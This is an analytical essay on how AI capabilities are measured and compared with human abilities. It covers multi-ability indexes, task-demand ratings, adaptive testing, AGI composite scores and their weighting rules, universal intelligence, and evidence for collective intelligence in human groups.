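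Average scores can hide such failures. About half the items on these questionnaires are reversed, so that agreement lowers the score. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. Sühr and colleagues cite a human sample whose averages ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 across the five traits, so this model would seem to have a normal human personality.

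Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests on AI. Their argument is stronger for personality than for tasks with right answers. In-field experts scored 81% on GPQA Diamond, and a model that scores 95% has done better on those questions whether or not it shares any mental trait with the experts. Inferring from those scores that the model is better at science requires measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same trait in the same way in both groups.

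### An index with four scales

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published an index that rates every test-taker, human or AI, on four abilities. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a weight for each ability. To predict a score, the index multiplies each ability by its weight, adds the results, subtracts the difficulty and converts the total to a score with an S-shaped curve. The curve starts at the score a test-taker would get by guessing, such as 25% on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

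An example with two abilities shows how this removes the contradiction. Suppose a person has a puzzle ability of 2 and a science ability of 0, and a model has a puzzle ability of 0 and a science ability of 2. A puzzle benchmark weights puzzle ability by 1.5 and science ability by 0.5, and its difficulty is 1. The person's total is 3 − 1 = 2, which the logistic curve converts to a score of 88%. The model's total is 1 − 1 = 0, which converts to 50%. On a science benchmark with the two weights swapped, the model scores 88% and the person 50%.

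The index still assumes measurement invariance, because it gives each benchmark the same weights and difficulty for people and models. If models score unexpectedly low on a benchmark, the index can only represent this as a lack of some ability that the benchmark requires. That may be correct, but the index doesn't test whether people and models instead solve the benchmark in different ways.

People enter the index as nine tiers:

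- average humans, and committees of them
- skilled generalists, and committees of them
- domain experts, and committees of them
- top performers
- high-school qualifiers and high-school top performers, who are entrants to a mathematics programme or strong exam candidates

Some tiers are based on very little evidence. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the skilled generalist tier is based on one computer science PhD student who does not especially like mathematics and scored 40%, and the domain expert tier is based on one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90%.

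"Committee" also has several meanings. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it means a majority vote of five people. On FrontierMath it means the share of problems that at least one of several teams solved (35%), and on two professional benchmarks it means how often experts agreed. The committee tiers are therefore not a consistent measure of what groups can do.

The group named each scale after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

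| Scale | Typical benchmarks | Best models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT (simple physics in pictures) | About level with skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP (knowledge relevant to weapons) | Above every human tier |
| Agentic Capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro (long work tasks) | Reaching skilled generalists |
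| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ (older question-answering tests) | Below people, but no current model took the main tests |

AI models lead people by a wide margin on individual science tests. On WMDP's chemistry questions, for example, experts with PhDs scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. But every model since 2023 is above the human tiers on the science scale, including models that could do very little scientific work. The group attributes this to the tests mostly rewarding wide recall, which is plausible because a chemist usually knows only one part of chemistry well.

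### How far to trust the four scales

The group estimated how well each version of the index would predict a score that was not used to fit it. On a logarithmic measure of the probability given to the correct scores, the version with four scales beat the version with one by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33, and beat the version with three by 191. Most of the improvement over one scale therefore came from adding the second and third.

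The improvement is real, but the comparison favors the four-scale version because the one-scale version had to fit all the benchmarks, including the eight that are inconsistent with a single scale. The test also involves predicting missing scores on known benchmarks, which is easier than predicting results on a new one.

The index's main weakness is missing data. Only 6% of possible test-taker and benchmark pairs have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the same analysis produced two different sets of scales.

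The group therefore added two assumptions. The first is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and committees at least as good as their members. The second is that each new model in a series, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the previous one, though the data can override this. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four scales. But the second assumption builds some progress over time into the index, which is awkward when the group uses the index to forecast progress.

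Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers much lower on Agentic Capabilities than the other six did, so that models would soon pass every tier. These four also placed the tiers higher on Fluid Intelligence, with the best models still below the average human. The two solutions fit the scores equally well. The six-to-four split can depend on where each run started, so it does not make the majority solution 60% likely.

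### Abstract puzzles after August

The finding that experts still led on abstract puzzles had little support even in August. The group's table of human results has no score for domain experts on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, the three benchmarks that define the scale. The experts' position on the scale came from the assumption that they are at least as good as generalists and from their results on other kinds of test.

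Newer results leave people little room to outscore AI on these puzzles. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 60% for the average person. The model's score comes from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The 100% human score often quoted for ARC-AGI-2 is a panel's score, which no single person achieved. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that between two and ten people tried each puzzle and at least two solved it, which was enough for the panel to get credit. Even an expert with a perfect score would lead GPT-6.2 Astra by only about four points.

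The index forecast that models would match domain experts on this scale in spring 2027. That now looks too late, at least for static puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 replaces these puzzles with small games that have no instructions, and counts how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration.

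### Rating tasks by what they demand

The four-scale index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from who does well on it. ADeLe instead rates each question on 18 dimensions before anyone answers it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote a scoring guide for each dimension. Eleven dimensions are kinds of thinking, such as logical reasoning, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

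A rating of 0 means a question makes no such demand, and the top rating is "5+". GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on.

A model's ability on each dimension is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Its average accuracy on the questions behind that estimate was 62%. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. Adding other models to the comparison would not change the ability either, though it can change an ECI value.

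Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low, a gap that an average of the four abilities would not show.

To test such predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model for each of 15 language models to predict whether the language model would answer a question correctly, based on the question's 18 ratings and the chance of guessing the answer. They then compared pairs of questions, one that the language model solved and one that it failed, and measured how often the solved question had the higher predicted chance of success. Random predictions would score 50%.

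| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% | 50% |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 81% | 50% |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 75% | about 50% |

An average is a weak baseline because it gives every question the same chance of success, so it can't do better than 50% here. The researchers also tested a stronger baseline, a language model they trained to predict success from the text of each question. It matched ADeLe on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on unfamiliar ones, and it took 300 hours of computing per model, compared with a few seconds for ADeLe.

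Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure appears to be the same pairwise measure, which was 88% for GPT-4o on familiar tasks and 85% on unfamiliar ones. If so, it does not mean that 88% of individual predictions were right.

The profiles also explain some contradictory claims about AI. According to Microsoft, one model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another, because the second is much more demanding. Abilities can also improve separately. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training to reason at length improved logic and mathematics even in small models. This supports the "contingent" explanation of the common factor, in which separate abilities have to be developed separately.

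Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as ratio scales, but this claim goes beyond their evidence. A ratio scale needs a meaningful zero, and theirs have one, since a question can require no chemistry. It also needs equal steps between levels, which good predictions don't establish. The ratings could apply to people, but all 15 test-takers were language models, so the study doesn't show whether a level-4 question is equally hard for people and models.

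### Levels that experts assign

The OECD compares AI with the full range of human skills on nine scales. These include language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity and vision, as well as robotics and handling objects, which text benchmarks omit. Each scale has five levels. In vision, a level 1 system does one task in tightly controlled conditions, while a level 5 system can do everything that human sight can.

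Experts assign the levels after reviewing benchmarks, existing systems and published research. In the first version, from June 2025, they put the best language models at level 3 in language, the best vision systems at level 3 in vision and GPT-4o at level 2 in social interaction. These ratings are now out of date, and the OECD calls the scales a beta version that will need revision.

Some of the scales also combine different abilities. Sony's robot dog AIBO and GPT-4o were both at level 2 in social interaction. AIBO has a body and a basic identity but solves few social problems, whereas GPT-4o remembers conversations well but has no body. Two systems at the same level on one scale can therefore differ as much as a profile is meant to show.

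The OECD scales should be better than a benchmark average at indicating which jobs a system could do. A high average on text benchmarks doesn't show whether a system can clean a kitchen, while a low level in handling objects suggests that it can't. But the OECD's account includes no test of how accurate such predictions are. The ADeLe Team similarly criticizes the levels for being based on experts' judgment instead of experimental results, though it accepts that a simpler scheme may suit policymakers.

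### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the previous answers. In the one-scale version with a fixed slope, the information from a question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. A question with a 50% chance of success gives 0.25 units and one with a 90% chance gives 0.09, so easy questions give little information about a strong model.

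Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, applied this to 65 models and 163 tasks. They described each model by one general ability that affects every question and three others that affect questions to different degrees. Their method chooses the question that should most reduce uncertainty about scores on the tasks they want to predict. After 16 questions, it predicted a model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points, and after 128 questions the error was below 6 points.

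For comparison, if a model would get half the questions right on some task, an estimate from 16 random questions on that task would typically be off by about 10 percentage points and would give no information about the other 111 tasks. The adaptive method does better because it also uses the results of earlier models. If models that solve one hard algebra problem usually do well on coding tasks, a correct answer to that problem raises the model's predicted coding score.

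Measuring several abilities instead of one helps less when there are few answers. When the researchers chose all the questions in advance, a one-scale version did about as well as the four-ability version until they had 32 answers. The four-ability version then did better until they had about 1,000 answers, at which point a separate regression for each task was the most accurate.

The 112 tasks were new only to the models being tested. Krumdick and colleagues already had 55 other models' answers to the same questions, so they knew which questions were hard. Adaptive testing therefore predicts how a new model will do on known tasks. ADeLe can predict how a known model will do on new tasks, which is closer to what is needed for forecasting capabilities that nobody has tested. Krumdick and colleagues also left reasoning models out of their main analysis, though a preliminary check suggested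 that the results apply to those models too.

### Wrong answers and admissions of ignorance

All these methods mainly use the share of tasks a model gets right. They usually treat a wrong answer and "I don't know" as the same failure, but a wrong answer is much worse for a user who can't check it.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the difference with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. It calculates how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions the model does not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published the previous month, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

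Suppose two models each get 100 out of 200 questions right. Of the other 100 questions, the first model answers 59 wrong and declines 41, so 63% of the answers it gives are right. The second answers 4 wrong and declines 96, so 96% of its answers are right. An index based on accuracy would give both models the same score.

The guessing rate, too, reflects more than ability. It depends partly on whether a model can tell what it doesn't know, which is one of ADeLe's 18 dimensions, and partly on how willing it is to answer anyway, which is a propensity. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0% but would be useless. Developers can also change the rate without teaching the model any new facts, so it should be reported alongside a capability score rather than included in it.

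### How many scales the data can support

If the average test-taker in the four-scale index has six scores, and these fill 6% of the table, there are about 100 benchmarks. Each benchmark has four weights and a difficulty, which makes about 500 unknowns, and each test-taker adds four more unknowns. The scores would outnumber the unknowns only with more than about 250 test-takers.

Adding models would not help much. Each new model adds six scores but also four unknowns, so there could never be more than 1.5 scores per unknown, compared with about five in Ho and colleagues' one-scale index. With six scales, each model would add as many unknowns as scores, leaving nothing to estimate the benchmarks from. The index therefore needs its extra assumptions, and four scales are close to the most that such sparse data could support.

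ADeLe can use 18 scales because it fixes the demands in advance and has thousands of answers from each model. But many of the demands are correlated, and Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted success almost as well as all 18. The other twelve may still help explain why a model fails, or matter for tasks that are rare in current benchmarks.

The number of scales also depends on who takes the tests. The ADeLe Team points out that, as with g in people, an ability does not appear as a factor if every model of one generation has it or if none does. The team adds that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three abilities and that their strengths are very uneven. But models could all be uneven in the same way, which a count of factors would not show.

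This may be why a separate scale for abstract puzzles appeared when data from people were added. Among models alone, Epoch AI found one large component and a second, borderline one. People were good at puzzles that most models failed, which added variation that the model-only data lacked. As models get better at those puzzles, the separate scale may become harder to detect, even if people and models still solve them in different ways.

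Researchers would need different data to tell whether people and models differ in ability or in how the tests work for them, because more scores of the present kind would not settle it. This would mean giving the same questions to a few hundred people, including experts for the abstract puzzles, and to many unrelated models, including current ones for the older tests. Researchers could then estimate each question's difficulty and weights separately for the two groups, and test measurement invariance instead of assuming it.

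## Combining unequal abilities into one score

Anyone can turn a set of ability scores into one number by choosing a weight for each ability and a rule for combining the weighted scores. But different choices can rank the same systems differently, so a combined score needs both good tests and a justification for its weights and rule.

### An average of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its score is the sum of results on ten abilities adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, each weighted 10%, so that 100% means AGI. Many of the tasks, such as summarising the ending of a story read the day before, are easy for people.

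| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

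These results are from October 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced both models. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* attributes the rise mainly to support for images and sound, better mathematics and a larger context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once). Images and sound account for 10 of the 30 points.

No ability can score above 100%, so the total reaches 100% only if every ability does. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore reads the definition as requiring an AI to match people in every ability. Whether we average the abilities or take the weakest one doesn't affect which systems reach 100%.

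Below 100%, how the abilities are combined makes a large difference. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% overall despite having a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile of abilities alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is an odd fit with a score that adds the parts up.

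The total can also mislead forecasters. A straight line through the two totals reaches 100% in early 2029, but a straight line through the two scores for memory storage stays at zero. In *Continual Learning*, chrhenning argues that this missing ability makes AGI's arrival impossible to predict.

### Equal weights are still a choice

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. With equal weights, the score depends on how the list divides up abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses a version of the human model that treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. Merging them in the table above leaves nine abilities and raises GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%.

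That version has 16 broad abilities, and the AGI definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell. If those six counted equally and GPT-5 scored zero on all of them, its total would be 36%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same human model but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and splits the other half among four cognitive abilities. A system with no body can't score above 50% under that scheme.

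The human model doesn't show which list is right, because it describes how people's scores correlate, not how much each ability matters. Statistical weights don't help either, because if every AI model scored zero on memory storage, the first principal component would give that ability no weight.

Benchmarks contain hidden weights too. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Someone who reports a model's overall accuracy on that exam has given mathematics 41% of the weight, whether or not they meant to.

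### How far strength can make up for weakness

The weights determine how much each ability counts, while the combining rule determines compensability, or how much strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Suppose one system scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three abilities, and another scores 0.6 on all three.

| Rule | (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.60 |
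| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, ranks the uneven system higher, while the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, ranks the even one higher. Raising the uneven system's weakest score from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much to its arithmetic mean as raising one of its best from 0.9 to 1. But the first improvement raises its geometric mean from 0.43 to 0.55, and the second raises it only to 0.45.

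All four rules belong to one family:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

The scores are s₁ to sₙ, and p sets how much high scores can compensate for low ones. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. The two systems tie when p is about 0.8, so a small drop from 1 to below that value reverses their order.

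Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that strong abilities can hide the complete absence of others in the AGI score. Fourati instead averages M(p) over every p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58%. (The 58% comes from the first version of the AGI paper, which gave GPT-5 one more point for working memory.) A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would get about 38% instead of 90%.

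The objection is good, but the number depends heavily on how Fourati handles scores of zero. When p is zero or negative, a single zero makes the whole result zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% only because of that replacement. Replacing the zero with 1% instead raises the geometric mean to 39% and Fourati's measure from 24% to about 36%.

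We can't determine the right floor from the test results, because a score of zero doesn't mean zero ability. Unlike the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean requires a true zero.

The results of strict rules also depend on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning is an average of its scores on five skills, including a zero for working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback. Fourati recalculates the reasoning score with a weighted geometric mean and gets 19%. If we divide abilities finely enough, almost everyone has a zero somewhere. A deaf mathematician with zero for auditory processing and full marks elsewhere would get 90% from the arithmetic mean and 0% from the geometric mean, and 0% is a strange measure of that person's general intelligence.

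Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% for two versions, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on another hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, because the two comparisons use different benchmarks and there is no reason for a percentage of human-level ability to equal a percentage of puzzles solved. A model that solved every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle would still score at most about 38% on Fourati's measure if it got zero on memory storage.

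### The same rules on newer models

Fourati also applied the measure to four models from 2025, using 17 benchmarks in place of the ten abilities. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67%. That figure isn't comparable with GPT-5's 24%, since the 17 benchmarks don't test the long-term memory storage that lowered GPT-5's score.

The reversal in the three-ability example also happens with the real scores of two other models. GPT-5.1's arithmetic mean on the 17 benchmarks is 58% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's is 57%. Their geometric means are 40% and 42%, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 moves ahead.

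The switch is caused by one benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can navigate a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. Without it, GPT-5.1 leads on the geometric mean too, by 46% to 43%. The benchmark should matter a great deal to somebody who wants an AI to operate a computer and hardly at all to somebody who wants help with chemistry, but neither mean can account for this difference.

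### Weighting every possible task

A more ambitious approach is to include every task, so that nobody has to choose a list. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, which could be a person or a program, takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards. A game of chess is one environment, and guessing the results of coin tosses is another. The formula covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1:

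Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler ones more weight by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but the correct answer on intelligence tests is 10.

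The formula produces some sensible rankings. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, gets a very low score because it could do nothing else. A simple program that learns which actions bring rewards scores higher, since it can exploit regularities in many environments. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. Nobody can compute the scores exactly either, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

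*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost entirely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex. But any set of weights with a finite total must put nearly all of it on a finite number of environments, so the objection is really about which environments get the weight. The formula has a more serious problem with how it distributes that weight.

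### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", a general-purpose computer that somebody has to choose. Suppose one machine can describe a maze in 3 bits and a card game in 6 (real descriptions would be much longer). The maze gets a weight of 1/8 and the card game 1/64. An agent that earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game scores 0.114 across both, while an agent with the opposite results scores 0.027. On a machine that needs 6 bits for the maze and 3 for the card game, the two agents' scores are swapped.

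Any general-purpose machine can simulate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines changes each length by at most the length of the translator. But a ten-bit change in length can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. An environment could give the maximum reward to every agent except those whose first action is the same as AIXI's, which never get any reward. Some reference machine gives that environment 99.9% of the weight. On that machine AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. By a similar construction, any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, gets arbitrarily close to the top score on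 some machine. The paper calls the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter had already accepted in 2007 that the choice of reference machine can change the ranking. They argued that the effect should be small for capable agents if only simple machines are allowed, and that the order of the simple agents they discussed was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. This is plausible, since the machine that punishes AIXI was built to do so. They also presented the formula as a definition rather than a practical test, and a definition can be useful even when nobody can calculate the value it defines.

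Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine. One attempt ranked machines by how easily they imitate one another, but Leike and Hutter report that the calculation has no solution. Another option is to require a short translator to and from a standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

A short translator is also weaker protection than it sounds. One of the biased machines in their proofs makes AIXI follow a favoured strategy unless that strategy's expected reward falls below 0.001, yet it needs only ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator that lets the standard machine run the biased machine's programs gets longer as the favoured strategy gets more complex, so requiring a short one offers the least protection against machines that favour very simple strategies, such as doing nothing.

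Universal intelligence therefore replaces the choice of a weight for each ability with the choice of a programming language. The formula precisely describes what a fully general score would involve, but it ranks two agents only after someone has chosen the language.

### When the weights do not matter

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4, since it scored at least as high on all ten abilities and higher on seven. Its weighted total is therefore higher whatever positive weights we choose. The gap between the two totals is the sum of each ability's weight times the gap on that ability, and in that sum seven terms are positive and the other three are zero.

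The size of the gap still depends on the weights. It is 30 points with equal weights, but it could be close to zero if nearly all the weight were on speed and memory storage, or close to 70 if nearly all were on reasoning. Dominance therefore supports the claim that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, but not the claim that it is twice as capable, or any claim about the pace of progress.

A single narrow loss is enough to break exact dominance. Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 17 benchmarks. It also beat GPT-5.1 on 16, but scored 76.2% to GPT-5.1's 76.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, so strictly speaking neither model dominates. Still, if the other 16 benchmarks shared their weight equally, the coding test would need more than 99% of the total weight to put GPT-5.1 ahead. A useful check on any ranking is therefore to ask how extreme the weights would have to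 be to reverse it. In the three-ability example, the uneven system loses its lead on the weighted average once its weak ability has more than 37.5% of the weight, which is not an extreme share.

Dominance also works only for a limited list of tasks. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, there is an environment that leads them to that situation, then rewards the first agent's choice forever and gives the second agent nothing, and another environment that does the reverse. A ranking can hold for every weighting only because people have already left out environments they consider absurd.

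### Letting a purpose set the weights

If neither system comes close to dominating the other, we can still rank them for a stated purpose. Dhar and colleagues define generality as a model's expected performance over a stated distribution of tasks. If 70% of a company's support requests are about billing and 30% are about technical faults, those shares are the weights, and the weighted average of the model's success rates is the proportion of requests it can be expected to handle. Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems can still have the same average when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

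Market value can supply weights for the economy as a whole. Money has a true zero and can be added up, so "twice the value of tasks done" is meaningful, while "twice as capable" isn't. Some benchmarks move toward this approach, such as GDPval, which is built on real work products.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a definition of AGI, because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. That is a good reason not to call a score based on economic value intelligence, but not a reason to avoid using it to measure economic usefulness. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers a stricter test that also starts from a purpose: whether an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. When Claude Opus 4.6 was a current model, Todd's answer was clearly no.

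Prices are awkward weights because they change, partly in response to AI. Suppose an economy spends $60 billion a year on translation and $40 billion on bookkeeping. System A can do 90% of the translation and 10% of the bookkeeping, which is worth $58 billion. System B can do half of each, which is worth $50 billion. If cheap AI then cuts spending on translation to $20 billion, A's work is worth $22 billion and B's is worth $30 billion. B now ranks above A, although neither system has changed. An index that tracks capability over time would have to fix prices at some date, as economists do when they measure growth without inflation.

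The purpose of the score can also help determine the combining rule. If a company can give each task to whichever system or person does it best, a weakness in one system matters little, and adding up the value of separate tasks is reasonable. A stricter rule is better when one system has to finish a long project alone and the project needs every ability.

Most cases lie in between, because systems can partly work around their weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers use large context windows to compensate for missing long-term memory, and web search for unreliable recall. They argue that the first workaround is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Researchers could measure part of this compensability by giving a system tasks that need its weak ability, letting it use its strong ones, and seeing how much of the lost performance it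 recovers. The result would probably differ between an afternoon's work and a month's, so no single value of p would be right for every purpose, even for one system.

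## Whether groups have a general intelligence of their own

Psychologists can test a group much as they test one person, by giving groups several tasks and checking whether those that do well on one also do well on the others. In 2010, American researchers found this pattern, called a positive manifold, and proposed a collective intelligence factor, c, as the counterpart of g. They also found that c was only weakly related to how intelligent the members were. If that is right, nobody can work out what a group can do by adding up its members' scores.

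Most later studies have also found positive correlations between groups' scores on different tasks. Researchers disagree about whether these correlations come from something about the group or simply from its members' intelligence, and about whether they extend to tasks with no right answer.

### The original experiments

Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested 699 people in two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed text. Each member also took an intelligence test alone. At the end, every group played checkers against a computer. The researchers kept this criterion task out of the test battery to see whether the battery could predict how well a group played.

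The ten correlations between the five tasks were all positive and averaged 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance and the second for 18%. Groups' c scores correlated at 0.52 with their results at checkers, compared with 0.18 for the members' average IQ and 0.13 for the highest IQ in the group. The correlations with checkers are imprecise because there were only 40 groups. The true correlation could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.72 for c, and from −0.14 to 0.47 for average IQ.

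The second study had 152 groups of two to five people. The criterion task was to design and build a model house, garage and pool with limited materials and under strict building codes. The first factor accounted for 44% of the variance and the second for 20%. The c scores again predicted performance on the criterion task, but less well. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* gives the correlation as 0.28.

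Woolley and colleagues compare their 43% with the 30 to 50% they consider typical of individual intelligence tests, but using only five tests raises the first component's share. Five mental tests with a correlation of 0.45, which is typical for individuals, would give 56%. With eleven tests, an average correlation of 0.28 would give about 35%, compared with at least 47% for the eleven-part Wechsler test in the Scottish sample. The group factor in these studies is too large to be chance but weaker than g.

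The c factor also depended much more on some tasks than on others. In the first study, it correlated at 0.86 with the visual puzzles and 0.80 with typing, but only 0.38 with brainstorming. Typing alone predicted the checkers results at 0.44, so the full battery predicted them only slightly better than its best single task did.

### What predicted a group's score

Woolley and colleagues then looked for features of a group that correlated with a high c score. They measured social sensitivity with the "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test, in which people judge what someone is feeling from a photograph of the eyes. Members of some groups also wore badges that recorded who was speaking.

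| Feature of the group | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Members' average IQ | 0.15 |
| Highest IQ in the group | 0.19 |
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Members' average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Unequal numbers of speaking turns | −0.41 |

Groups where a few people did most of the talking tended to score lower. Groups with more women scored higher, largely because the women did better than the men on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

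This study offers only thin evidence for its best-known conclusion, that social skill matters more to a group than intelligence does. The correlations for social sensitivity and average IQ differ by only 0.11, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* adds that many people score near the top of the eyes test, so the test may not distinguish well between them. Its full title gives the recipe for a good pair as equal parts cognitive ability and confidence "plus a pinch of social sensitivity".

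A low correlation between groups' average IQ and their results does not show that IQ stops mattering when people work together, because averages vary less than individual scores. When 63 people did the design task alone, their IQs correlated with their results at 0.33. Among groups, the correlation with average IQ was only 0.18. The groups in the second study had 3.8 members on average, so if people joined groups at random, average IQ would have about a quarter of the variance of individual IQ. That would be enough to lower the correlation from 0.33 to 0.18 if an extra point of average IQ helped a group exactly as much as an extra point of IQ helped a person working alone, and if everything else varied as much among groups as among individuals. The last assumption is debatable, because members' other talents would partly average out too.

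### The pooled evidence for c

The same researchers and their collaborators have since found the factor in Germany and Japan, and among students and online gamers. The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor that also predicted performance on tasks outside the battery. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and the factor accounted for 44% of the variance, almost the same as in 2010.

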